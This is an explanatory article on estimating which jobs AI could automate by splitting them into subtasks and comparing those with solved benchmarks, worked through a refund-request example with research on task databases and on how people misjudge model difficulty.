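# Judging what AI can automate by splitting a job into subtasks and comparing them with solved benchmarks

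## What is the method and what is it meant to answer?

Judging automation by subtasks is a method for estimating whether an AI model could do a particular job. An evaluator splits the job into subtasks, each small enough to compare with a single kind of test question, and asks whether each looks easier or harder than test questions that models already answer well. If no subtask looks harder, the job is a candidate for automation. Lukas Finnveden, whose Alignment Forum profile lists him as a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained the method in a December 2020 discussion under his post about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had described earlier that year.

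In customer service, for example, a customer tells an online shop that her kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back, and a representative deals with the request. The shop's owner wants to know whether a model could handle such requests without the representative. Anyone who has a capable model can try it on the work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* did this in February 2026 with three tasks that the research organisation's staff had done. Comparing the work with test questions is for people who cannot run such a trial, because the model does not exist yet or because nobody has connected it to the shop's order system. Finnveden could not have run one because he wanted to know what successors much larger than GPT-3 would be good for.

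### The terms

The examples here come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen sets of language tasks.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In the Winograd benchmark, the model has to say which word a pronoun refers to. A question from Winogrande, a harder successor, is roughly "Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so he had less time to get ready for school. Who is 'he'?" A *solved benchmark* is one on which the best models score near the maximum or match the human score. Winograd was close to solved in 2020, when GPT-3 scored 88.6%, a few points below the estimated human score. GPT-3 scored 77.7% on Winogrande, where people get 94%, so that benchmark was still unsolved.

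The *training objective* is what a model is rewarded for during training. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This objective affects benchmark scores. LAMBADA, for example, asks for the last word of a passage. A model that has only learned to continue text has not been trained to recognize that the answer must end the sentence, so it also assigns probability to other plausible next words.

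*Few-shot prompting* means showing a model a few worked examples in its input, without changing the model. To get a translation, the user types several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then a new English sentence, after which the model continues in French. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, because that was how many fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token input. On LAMBADA, a few examples helped GPT-3 predict the last word of a passage, raising its score from 76.2% to 86.4%.

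*Finetuning* means training a trained model further on examples of a particular kind of task, which changes the model. It typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller language model, was finetuned on 125,000 examples for SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tests, and scored 69.0. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per test in its prompt, and the best finetuned system scored 89.0.

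### From benchmark scores to kinds of work

The procedure grew out of a forecast. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, took the scores of the eight model sizes that Brown and colleagues had trained and asked how they would rise if somebody built larger ones. To put different tests on one scale he used

normalised score = (accuracy − score from guessing) / (highest possible score − score from guessing).

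On HellaSwag, for instance, the model must pick the right ending for a story from four options, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 79.3%. If the highest possible score is 100%, the normalised score is about 72%.

He then plotted these scores against the models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, and used published formulas linking loss to model size and data to estimate how much computation a given score would require. He fitted both straight lines and s-shaped curves, and preferred the s-shaped ones as a middle guess, though he suspected they would underestimate progress. He estimated that near-optimal scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more computation, which would cost about $1 billion at the time. He thought five to six orders of magnitude were more likely than not to be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. He guessed that better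 software and cheaper hardware would reduce that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. In 2023 Finnveden collected the post together with two follow-ups that check the curves against newer models.

A curve of this sort does not show what anyone could do with the model at the end of it. Finnveden's post separates the question of whether a scaled-up GPT-3 would be more intelligent than people across a vast range of domains from the question of whether it could perform economically useful tasks. The subtask method addresses the second question. It assesses one kind of work at a time, and its results matter most if AI changes the economy by taking over such tasks one after another.

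For the work itself, he borrowed a list from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimated when AI might transform the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now credits the report with foresight about scaling but finds its headline date, around the 2050s, no longer plausible. Cotra's report uses the idea of a task's effective horizon length, which is how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse at the task. For GPT-3 that is a single token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. For the task of learning how to learn, it might be several days of data, perhaps 100,000 times as long. Shorter horizons give quicker feedback, which makes training cheaper.

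Cotra's examples of short-horizon work, as the post quotes them, fall under three headings:

- Customer service and telemarketing, where each exchange is brief but the model has to cope with accents, background noise, different words for the same thing and special requests. A start-up called Apprente, which McDonald's had bought, was already automating drive-through orders.
- Personal assistance, such as scheduling, booking restaurants and medical appointments, and sending routine emails.
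- Research assistance, such as copy-editing, hunting down citations, summarising papers, writing routine code and finding errors in code.

Finnveden expected that a system with near-optimal benchmark scores could quite easily be adapted to all of these tasks. He thought some benchmarks directly tested abilities the work requires, such as understanding ambiguous text, storing the answers to many questions, and searching a text for information and noticing when it is missing, at which point a human has to step in. None of them tested code, but he included routine code because GPT-3 already wrote it well enough to suggest to him that it was about as hard as the other language tasks.

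He also limited the claim in other ways. High scores would give little direct evidence that a model could form long-term plans, understand a particular person deeply or come up with new scientific ideas, and he did not expect them to be enough to automate most human economic activity. In the discussion, he agreed that they would not be enough to automate whole professions such as journalism, accounting or teaching. A model's ability to do a task also doesn't determine what it costs to use. He estimated that at one cent per word, a model costs as much as a person paid $10 an hour who gets through 15 words a minute.

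### The procedure

The post moves from scores to work in a few sentences, and one of its readers, a researcher in natural language processing, doubted that the scores had much bearing on automation at all. Finnveden's answer contains the method. He called his own reasoning at this point very fuzzy and offered the procedure to make it somewhat more explicit. Written out as steps, it goes like this:

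1. Take a task that somebody might want to automate and divide it into subtasks. One of these is the choosing subtask, that is, working out which subtask to do next.
2. Collect the benchmarks that models have more or less solved, counting those on which a model does well after few-shot prompting.
3. Ask of each subtask whether it seems easier or harder than the questions in those benchmarks. Knowledge of what a benchmark tests may help here, for example that the model can usually tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, or whether a hypothesis follows from a statement.
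4. If every subtask seems no harder, conclude that a model can probably do the task. If one seems harder, the solved benchmarks give no such assurance.

In his answer, he spelled out only the division into subtasks and the question in step 3. The other steps follow from the surrounding text, and the rule in step 4 is the natural reading of his asking that question "for each subtask". For the cracked kettle, the procedure means checking whether everything the representative does between opening the message and closing the case has a matching question that is at least as hard and that models already get right.

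He named three obstacles himself, in this order.

The procedure assumes there is some way to divide a task into subtasks. Jobs do not come with a list of their parts, and the subtask of choosing is easy to leave out because people do it without noticing.

A judgment about whether AI can automate a task also has to allow for the task's distance from the training objective, which is how much it differs from what the model was trained to do. The further a task is from predicting internet text, the more finetuning the model will need. Finnveden's post had already offered this distance as an explanation for GPT-3's uneven results. The model did very well at finishing passages, which is close to what it had trained on, and poorly on many reading tests. On QuAC, where the questions come from dialogues between a teacher and a student, Brown and colleagues report 44.3 for GPT-3 with few-shot prompting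 and 74.4 for the best finetuned system.

The last obstacle is comparing the examples used in a benchmark with those available for a job. A benchmark result might show that a model succeeded after seeing 50 examples in its prompt, all in exactly the same format as the question. A company automating a job is more likely to have, say, 5,000 finetuning samples that show what to do in situations similar to the next one but not identical. The method requires an estimate of how the 50 compare with the 5,000, and in 2020 Finnveden had no figure for this.

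### Why few-shot scores, if the work goes to finetuned models?

That conversion is needed because Finnveden did not expect companies to automate work with the same technique used on benchmarks. He wrote that no job would be automated by describing it to an immensely powerful model and adding ten examples. Real work is broader than a benchmark, so each example is longer and more are needed to cover the variety of cases. Finetuning is also so effective that companies could use it to automate a task long before few-shot prompting was good enough, and they would have no reason to wait.

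He objected to using the scores of finetuned models because high scores are too easy for them to get. Suppose that the people who wrote a set of true-or-false questions tended to put the word "not" in the false ones. A model trained on 125,000 such questions can learn to answer "false" whenever "not" appears, and score well without processing what the sentences mean. Brown and colleagues also warn that a more flexible model trained on narrower data has more room to exploit accidental patterns, so a finetuned model that nominally performs at human level may be worse at the underlying task than its score suggests.

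Thirty-two examples in a prompt are hardly enough to reveal such a habit. The model's parameters also stay the same from one benchmark to the next, so any shortcuts it uses have to work across all the tests it is given. Finnveden thought shortcuts that broad were far more likely to carry over to new tasks of similar difficulty, and he did not much mind whether people called them reasoning or statistics. His post therefore sets the bar at a single model that matches people on almost all the datasets, with at most 100 examples from each. A finetuned model that matched people on any one dataset would not have impressed him much.

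The method uses the few-shot score to measure a model's capability and treats finetuning as a way to put the model to work later. This is a strict standard. Finnveden noted that models of GPT-3's size could already automate some of the listed work if engineers put enough effort into finetuning them. He called his estimate a very shaky upper bound, since companies will automate in whichever way is cheapest.

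### The inference underneath

The method assumes that a model's success on one task is evidence that it can complete another of similar difficulty. This reasoning applies to any task, but benchmarks are convenient because people record progress on them. The evidence can be stronger or weaker. Finnveden said that he would revise his expectations about AI differently if he heard that models would reach near-optimal performance on some benchmark, with fewer than 100 examples, in 2022 rather than 2032, and that hearing this about dozens of benchmarks would change his expectations by more than a trivial amount.

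To get from there to a verdict on the refund request, several things have to hold:

- The list of subtasks is complete, and a model that can do each of them can do them together.
- A person's sense of what is hard carries over to models, at least on average. Finnveden granted that people judge this badly. He assumed that they are as likely to overrate the difficulty of a benchmark question, relative to a question from outside, as to underrate it.
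- The benchmark questions are a fair sample of the questions one could put to the model. Few-shot prompting helps with this, but it does not keep test questions out of the training text. Brown and colleagues found 132 Winograd questions in GPT-3's, although in a different format and with only a small apparent effect on the score.
- A high score stands for enough reliability. Finnveden guessed that an error rate of 0.1% to 1% would do for all the work on his list, and that 90% on benchmarks filtered for difficulty would correspond to at least 99% in ordinary exchanges.
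- Finetuning can make up for the distance between the work and the training objective, with an amount of data that somebody can actually collect.

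## How is a job split into subtasks, and what does the list miss?

Finnveden's procedure starts from a list of subtasks, but he did not explain how to get one. An evaluator could watch somebody do the job and write down its parts. Most research on AI and work instead uses ready-made lists, drawn from either descriptions of what workers do or records of what people ask AI models to do.

### Lists of what workers do

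Economists began splitting jobs into tasks to explain why computers replaced some workers and made others more valuable. Older models could not show this because they treated all labour as a single input. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed that it matters whether a task is routine, meaning that a programmer can write explicit rules for a machine to do it. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 literature review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, finds this distinction insufficient for language models. These models learn implicit rules from large amounts of data, so they can take over some mental work that nobody had managed to put into explicit rules.

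In later versions of the task approach, a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. The firm has nothing to sell until every task is done. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give the example of a car, where welding the chassis does not make up for missing brakes. Finnveden's rule is similar, because one subtask that looks too hard is enough reason to withhold a favourable verdict.

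The tasks usually come from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which draws on surveys of people who know each occupation. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), version 30.2 has 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, or about 20 tasks per occupation. Each task is a short statement, such as "Refer unresolved customer grievances to designated departments for further investigation." O\*NET labels each task as core or supplementary and records how often it is done. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) lists seven frequency classes, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more".

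O\*NET also groups tasks into broader activities that many occupations share. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, counts about 2,000 detailed activities, 332 intermediate ones and 41 generalised ones. "Refer customers to appropriate personnel" is a detailed activity, and "Resolving Conflicts and Negotiating with Others" is a generalised one. An evaluator who uses O\*NET therefore has four levels of detail to choose from, from tasks to generalised activities, before judging what AI can do.

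The database also has importance ratings, which researchers use to weight tasks when scoring an occupation. In the best-known example, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues had both people and a language model judge whether a language-model tool would at least halve the time a worker needs for each task without lowering the quality. Tasks that pass this test count as "exposed" to AI. Researchers who scored the International Labour Organization's classification of jobs in a similar way had no importance ratings, so they gave every task equal weight.

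A weighted score estimates how much of an occupation AI could speed up, and it lets a high rating on one task make up for a low rating on another. Finnveden's rule does not allow this kind of offsetting. If a model cannot tell when a refund request needs a colleague's attention, it is little help to the shop's owner that spotting these requests takes only a few minutes of the representative's day.

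O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, the people whose labour goes into building AI systems, as Lund, Euyang and colleagues note in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review from Cohere Labs. It also lacks task statements for many broad "All Other" occupations, a gap reported in *GDPval* (2025), which used the database in testing AI models on real work assignments.

### Lists of what people ask AI to do

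Records of AI use show which tasks people already give to a model. Tomlinson and colleagues took 200,000 anonymised conversations that people in the United States had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, summarised what the user wanted and, separately, what the chatbot did. The researchers ranked the 332 intermediate activities by similarity to each summary, and GPT-4o then decided which ones matched. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of matching activities had nothing in common. For example, a mechanic who asks why an engine stalls is trying to repair it, while the chatbot is giving an explanation.

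For each occupation they then calculated

applicability = sum over activities of (completion rate × scope × weight).

The completion rate is the share of an activity's conversations in which the chatbot finished the user's task, as judged by another language-model classifier. Scope is the share in which the chatbot showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight, taken from O\*NET's ratings, reflects how important the activity is to the occupation. Activities that make up less than 0.05% of usage count as zero. The researchers chose this threshold to minimise the number of occupations with all or none of their activities covered, and warn that the absolute scores depend heavily on it. Customer service representatives score high compared with other occupations, but this does not show whether a chatbot could do the whole job.

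Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a finer list in its Economic Index, which matches conversations to individual O\*NET tasks. A 2026 version combines work-related chats with traffic from software that other companies have built on Claude. *Who Counts as Exposed?* points out that the resulting measure depends partly on Eloundou and colleagues' earlier ratings. If their raters judged that a language model would not help with a task, the task scores zero however often people are observed using Claude for it.

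A task can also be missing from the records even though a model could do it. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies. Eloundou and colleagues rated this task as fully exposed, and Anthropic agrees that a language model could in theory speed it up, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. Legal limits and the need for special software or human checks can keep a possible use from spreading.

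The results also depend on whose conversations a researcher looks at. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, estimated how employment in different occupations changed after ChatGPT's release, then repeated the analysis with scores from other platforms. The estimate changed by a factor of 1.9, and a single vendor's consumer and business channels gave results with opposite signs. O\*NET is the better starting point for a complete list of subtasks, because usage records contain only what people have tried to delegate. The records are more useful afterwards, for checking whether anyone has used a model for a particular subtask.

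### The refund request in five parts

O\*NET's tasks describe a whole occupation, so the evaluator still has to write a list for the customer with the cracked kettle. The representative's work on her request has five parts:

1. Understand what the customer wants.
2. Find the order and the rule that applies.
3. Decide whether the rule allows a refund.
4. Make the refund in the company's system.
5. Choose which of these to do next, including when to hand over to a colleague.

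The entry for customer service representatives on O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, has 15 tasks. Some of them, such as reviewing insurance policies and selling additional services, have nothing to do with the kettle. These come closest to the five subtasks:

| Subtask | Closest match among the O\*NET tasks | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the customer wants | "obtain details of complaints" | Part of a task that also includes taking orders and cancelling accounts |
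| Find the order and the rule | Compare disputed merchandise with requisitions and invoices | Covers the order; the only rules mentioned in the entry's tasks are insurance terms |
| Decide whether the rule allows a refund | "assess validity of complaints" | Part of a task that also includes gathering the information |
| Make the refund | "refunding money" | One of three examples of how to resolve a complaint |
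| Choose what to do next | Refer unresolved grievances to other departments | Covers only the handover |

The comparison also reveals work missing from the five-part list. According to O\*NET, representatives keep records of what they did, notify customers of the outcome and check that the right changes were made. A refund involves all three. An evaluator could add them as separate subtasks or, as here, treat them as parts of making the refund.

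O\*NET covers the choosing subtask less fully. None of its 15 tasks includes looking up the order before asking for a photograph, or going back to the customer because two orders match her description. The closest matches are elsewhere in the entry, so an evaluator who copied only the task statements would miss them. "Organizing, Planning, and Prioritizing Work" is one of the 22 generalised activities, and the list of abilities includes "Problem Sensitivity", the ability to tell that something is wrong or likely to go wrong. In addition, 68% of survey respondents reported making decisions every day.

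The task statements are not listed in working order either. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), which presents a theory of how AI changes the division of work, used a GPT model to arrange each occupation's tasks in a sequence. A fixed sequence helps with routine requests, but the representative's next step often depends on the result of the last one. If she finds no order under the customer's name, she should ask for the order number before considering the refund rule.

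### One subtask, cut in two ways

The verdict can change with how finely the job is split, even if the job and the model stay the same. Suppose the shop refunds goods damaged in delivery if the customer reports the damage within 14 days, and one subtask is to decide whether this rule allows a refund.

Suppose an evaluator treats "Should this customer get her money back?" as one subtask, without splitting it further. The decision involves evidence, the shop's usual practice and someone else's money, and few questions in a language benchmark resemble it. A careful evaluator would probably rate it harder than the solved benchmarks, so handling the refund request would not count as automatable.

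Another evaluator cuts the decision into three questions:

- Does the message imply that the kettle was already cracked when it arrived?
- Did the customer write within 14 days of delivery?
- Do these two facts, together with the rule, imply a refund?

The question about dates needs only subtraction. The other two require judging whether a statement follows from a text, which Finnveden gives as an example of what a model that does well on the benchmarks can generally work out. All three look easy, so the request passes.

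But the shorter questions leave out part of the decision. A representative responsible for all of it might also wonder whether the customer dropped the kettle, whether she has claimed for three others this year, and whether to ask for a photograph. The choosing subtask now has to cover these doubts, which includes noticing when the three answers are not enough. This makes it harder, so an evaluator who splits a job more finely should look at it again. It also helps to ask whether someone who answered all the small questions correctly would have made the right decision. Even then, small errors can add up across the subtasks.

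In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology split up all the tasks in O\*NET. They argue that these tasks are compound, which often makes it hard to tell which element matters in a given situation. They reduced 20,950 tasks to 15,989 "atomic activities", each consisting of a verb and an object. For example, "Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs" becomes "Select method". This makes occupations easier to compare, but the shorter phrase leaves out the genetics that makes the task difficult.

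Cai and colleagues arrange the activities in family trees and assume that if AI can do a general activity, it can probably do the more specialised ones below it. If it can write, it can probably write reports and emails. They allow for exceptions, such as deeply personal love letters. An evaluator who relies on this assumption has to find the exceptions, which requires the details of the original task. For example, a model that can refund money in general may still fail when the customer's card has expired.

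### Unforeseen cases and accountability

The language researcher who questioned Finnveden's post doubted that any list of subtasks, however detailed, could capture a job. Workers handle unforeseen situations well because they understand their job and what the business needs. When instructions are unclear, they also consider wider social goals, ethical standards, the people they answer to and what the author of the rule probably meant. Suppose the kettle looked fine on arrival but cracked the first time the customer boiled water. The shop's rule doesn't clearly cover this, so the representative has to guess what the shop would want.

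Task lists can make such cases even less visible. *Future of Work with AI Agents* kept only tasks that can be done on a computer and that workers do more than once a month, among other conditions, which left 2,131 of the 18,796. This is reasonable for a study of common digital work, but it removes rare tasks, and an unforeseen case may never have been on the original list.

When Finnveden asked for a real example, outside criminal justice, of accountability holding back automation, the researcher offered journalism. A journalist's task is to report the news, which requires more than writing articles that readers cannot tell from human writing, the skill people cite as evidence of GPT-3's abilities. Journalists decide what is newsworthy, whom to approach, what to ask and which sources to trust on which points. They also build relationships with sources and agree with them on how to present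 what they disclose, and the news outlet is accountable for all of it. The researcher could not see how to turn this work into inputs and outputs for a model without reproducing nearly everything a person can perceive and do. Rewriting other outlets' stories does fit that format, but it was already easy to automate.

The researcher had a similar worry about customer service, where representatives work with complicated, badly designed computer systems. To automate their job, a company would have to make every action in those systems available to a program and write down its policies in a form the program can use. A self-service web page might then be just as useful as a chatbot. The researcher concluded that knowing exactly what we want and describing it precisely is basically the condition for automating a task with traditional software.

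Finnveden replied that for machine learning, people only need to recognise the result they want, not specify the steps. Nobody can specify the steps for identifying birds, yet a trained model does it far better than any hand-written program. Training requires a large enough model and either many examples or an environment that can produce them. He also thought that the company's computer systems were a smaller problem than language, because a model can always fall back on the screens that people use, which limits the difficulty. He expected that once a model could handle most of the ambiguity in ordinary language, engineers would need less than a year to train it to use programming interfaces.

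He partly accepted the point about accountability. People like to have reasons for failures, so they might demand somewhat more reliability from a machine, though he doubted that the difference would be drastic. He had his own doubt about journalism, because he thought a much larger GPT-3 would not do the work well enough, whoever was accountable.

Using the bird example, the researcher said that someone still has to decide whether a cartoon bird counts, or whether the goal is to count individual birds, and then build something useful around the model.

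Finnveden's reply works well for most refund requests. A manager who reads closed cases can tell good decisions from bad ones without knowing how the representative reached them, and the shop can use those cases as examples. The reply works less well for the kettle that cracked on first use, where two managers might disagree about the right result. It also leaves open who is responsible if the model pays a fraudster. The owner can put a person in charge or limit how much the model may refund, but neither is a subtask to compare with a test question.

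Some indirect evidence suggests that accountability matters. When Cai and colleagues sorted 13,275 applications from an online directory of AI software into their activity categories, they found none under "Authorize" or "Assign". They suggest that people may prefer to make such decisions themselves, partly because of concerns about accountability, but did not test this. The directory is also weak evidence about software that companies build for their own use.

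### Disagreement about the lists

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a list of tasks might leave out skills that a job tacitly requires, and that their results would largely not hold if most work did not really divide into tasks. Lund and colleagues say their scores do not account for knowledge that workers cannot fully put into words, relationships with other people, or the way tasks fit together in a workflow. Tomlinson and colleagues also write that the "connecting glue between tasks" is part of the value of work.

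Raters also disagree about the tasks that are on the lists. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three recent AI models the same tasks and Eloundou and colleagues' rating instructions. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57%. Lund and colleagues report that the models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that combine mental and physical work, while their ratings of purely physical or purely linguistic work were stable. They take this as a sign that task lists work worst where judgment and relationships matter. The pattern has exceptions. Accountants mostly work at a desk, but Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude 4.5 rated them as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower.

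The ratings can be closer together with other instructions. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models rated 17,951 pairings of occupations and tasks, and their average scores were 29.2, 29.8 and 33.6. These ratings also had a correlation of about 0.9 with Eloundou and colleagues' scores. Without the tasks that each model had ruled out as physically infeasible, the correlation fell to about 0.4, so much of the agreement came from separating physical work from the rest. That distinction does not help with rating an online refund request, which the representative can handle without physical work.

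People disagree about which item on a list describes a piece of work. Tomlinson and colleagues had human raters match 195 conversations to O\*NET's intermediate activities. The raters' agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa, was about 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers blame unclear boundaries between the activities and say many cases have no clear right answer.

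A list can also go out of date because of the automation it is meant to predict. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that exposure scores describe how work is done now, whereas companies often reorganise the work when they adopt a new technology. The shop could replace messages with a form on which customers select their order, tick "arrived damaged" and upload a photograph. Nobody would then have to work out from a message what the customer wants, so it would no longer matter whether a model could do that subtask.

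## Can people tell whether a subtask is easier than a solved benchmark task?

After listing the subtasks, the evaluator compares each one with the questions that models already answer well and judges which is harder. Finnveden granted that people do this badly, but expected their mistakes to be unbiased. Such mistakes would roughly cancel out over many comparisons.

### What would make the judgement biased?

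The language researcher who argued with Finnveden gave one reason to expect bias. People judge how hard a question is by the concepts they would need to solve it, but a model may solve it in some other way. If people's mistakes depend on what people find easy, the mistakes will be biased in a predictable direction, and making more comparisons won't remove them.

The choice of benchmarks is another source of bias. Suppose ten benchmarks look equally hard to the evaluator, and models have solved three of them. Models probably solved those three because they are easier for models than they look. A new subtask that looks just as hard resembles a random draw from all ten, so an evaluator who compares it only with the solved three will be too optimistic. Finnveden's original bar requires a single model to match people on almost all the datasets, which largely avoids this problem because it leaves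 few failures out of the comparison. His later procedure mentions only the solved tasks, so it is still open to this bias.

Unbiased mistakes make the method too cautious, because one subtask that looks too hard is enough to withhold approval. Suppose a model can do all five parts of the refund request, and the evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly rating each part as too hard. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one part really is too hard, and the evaluator has a 10% chance of missing that, the request wrongly passes at most 10% of the time. A bias towards optimism, however, can make the method approve jobs that the model will fail at.

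### Experiments on what people expect

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, and the survey produced 18,972 examples of this reasoning.

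For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, they could go wrong even on questions with almost the same wording. One question described a football team whose players swap positions and asked where Claire ends up. After seeing a correct answer, participants were more confident about a nearly identical question that asked about Alice. Llama-2 70B, a model released by Meta in 2023, answered only the question about Claire correctly.

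Vafa and colleagues then trained BERT, the older language model, to imitate the participants, and checked how well the imitated beliefs matched what eight models could really do. For each question they calculated

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 describes a user who relies on the model whenever success seems more likely than not, and setting it to 99 describes one who wants to be 99% sure. With the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. With the 99% threshold it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a far smaller model, had 0.392. That gap is narrow and all eight models are now old. Still, the reversal is awkward for a shop that wants few errors, because GPT-4's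 good answers encouraged confidence about questions it got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also use an invented case to show how a more capable model can be worse to rely on. In it, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user impressed by the second model's multivariable calculus may also give it single-variable problems, and end up with more errors than someone who uses the first model for arithmetic alone.

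The participants were members of the public who had seen a single answer, whereas Finnveden's evaluator would know the results of dozens of benchmarks. More evidence should help, but it may not remove a consistent bias. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) looked for such a bias using 414 school mathematics problems. It measured each problem's difficulty for people by the share who got it wrong in a paid test. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and the average person solved 67%, but the model's success on a problem was not correlated with its difficulty for people.

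Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder. The 222 people who predicted the performance of a randomly chosen person lowered their estimates as the problems got harder for people, with a slope of −0.65. For the 911 who predicted ChatGPT's performance, the slope was −0.32, although the true slope was about zero. They therefore overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems relative to hard ones, which is evidence against Finnveden's assumption, at least for that model. The error matters because the procedure approves a subtask when it looks easier than a solved question, and ChatGPT's failures on such subtasks would have surprised people. It would do little harm if the evaluator compared questions that people find equally hard.

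Feedback helped only partly. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI and learned after each whether their pick had succeeded. People solved 78% of one set of problems and 23% of the other, while the AI solved 66% of each set. The best policy was to use the AI only for the set that people found hard, but 34% of participants chose it for both. That share fell to 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI as a "black box" without a name or other human features.

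People make similar errors outside mathematics. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their predictions were closer to people's choices than to the model's. The experiment in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. An evaluator with that expectation would infer too much about a subtask from a high score on an unrelated benchmark.

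### Do models fail where people expect them to?

Finnveden's step doesn't require perfect judgement. It would be useful if models at least tended to fail on tasks that look hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that they do. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical text tasks such as rearranging a schedule. For each question, they used people's own expectations to estimate what percentage of people would fail. Accuracy fell as this percentage rose for nearly every model and benchmark.

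The study found no level of difficulty at which the models reliably succeeded, except in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. People's difficulty ratings gave some indication of the odds of success, but a model that solved hard anagrams could still fail at easy ones. The procedure relies on the opposite assumption, that success on a harder question is good evidence of success on an easier one.

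Dreyfuss and Raux, by contrast, found no correlation. The range of difficulty may explain why the results differ. Their problems all came from school tests, while the sums in Zhou and colleagues' study ran from one digit to 100 digits. If so, an evaluator can put some trust in a large difference in apparent difficulty but very little in a small one.

Errors in the forecast would matter less if users caught the model's failures afterwards. Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark model outputs as right or wrong, and found that people seldom accepted a wrong answer only when the tasks were easy additions or a wider range of anagrams. Professionals can miss failures too. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), first released as a working paper in 2023, reports an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of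 whom used GPT-4 while others worked without AI. The figures here come from Business Data Solutions' summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). On creative work for a new product, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality. The researchers designed another task so that the model would fail, a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got the case right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it.

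In their abstract, Dell’Acqua and colleagues describe tasks on which AI helps and tasks on which it does harm as having a "seemingly similar level of difficulty". They chose the business case because it was hard for GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show how common such misleading tasks are, and a current model might well solve it. But it does show that experienced people often failed to notice that the model had misled them, even when they could see its work.

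### Newer models

The models in all these experiments answered without the long written reasoning that newer models produce, and Zhou and colleagues warn that reasoning models may behave differently. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) tested reasoning models on 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. GPT-5.1 solved 8.8% of the problems when it had to answer at once and 93.2% when it could reason at length.

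The exam's designers give each problem three or four points according to how hard they think it is, and the exam authority publishes the share of students who got it wrong. The points explained 15% of the variation in models' accuracy across problems without extended reasoning and 5% with it, while the students' error rates explained 27% and 18%. The points were a weak predictor partly because they take only two values, but even the error rates left most of the variation unexplained. Measured difficulty still predicted accuracy better than the designers' judgement did. This helps explain the interest in demand profiles, which rate what a task requires, and time horizons, which use the time it takes a skilled person.

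Park and colleagues also found that when two models have nearly the same total score, one can fail on problems that most students get wrong and the other on problems that most students solve. A benchmark average doesn't show this difference. If the shop's owner is choosing between two such models for simple, frequent requests, the one that fails on hard problems is the better choice.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found the same trend within a single model, GPT-OSS-20B. The more reasoning the model was allowed, the less its failures matched what people find hard. So people's judgments of difficulty may predict model failures less well as models improve.

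However, *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether models can predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, found that they did better on predictions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to make. The models' own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. This suggests asking people who know the work, such as experienced representatives for the refund request, rather than asking the model whether it can do the subtask.

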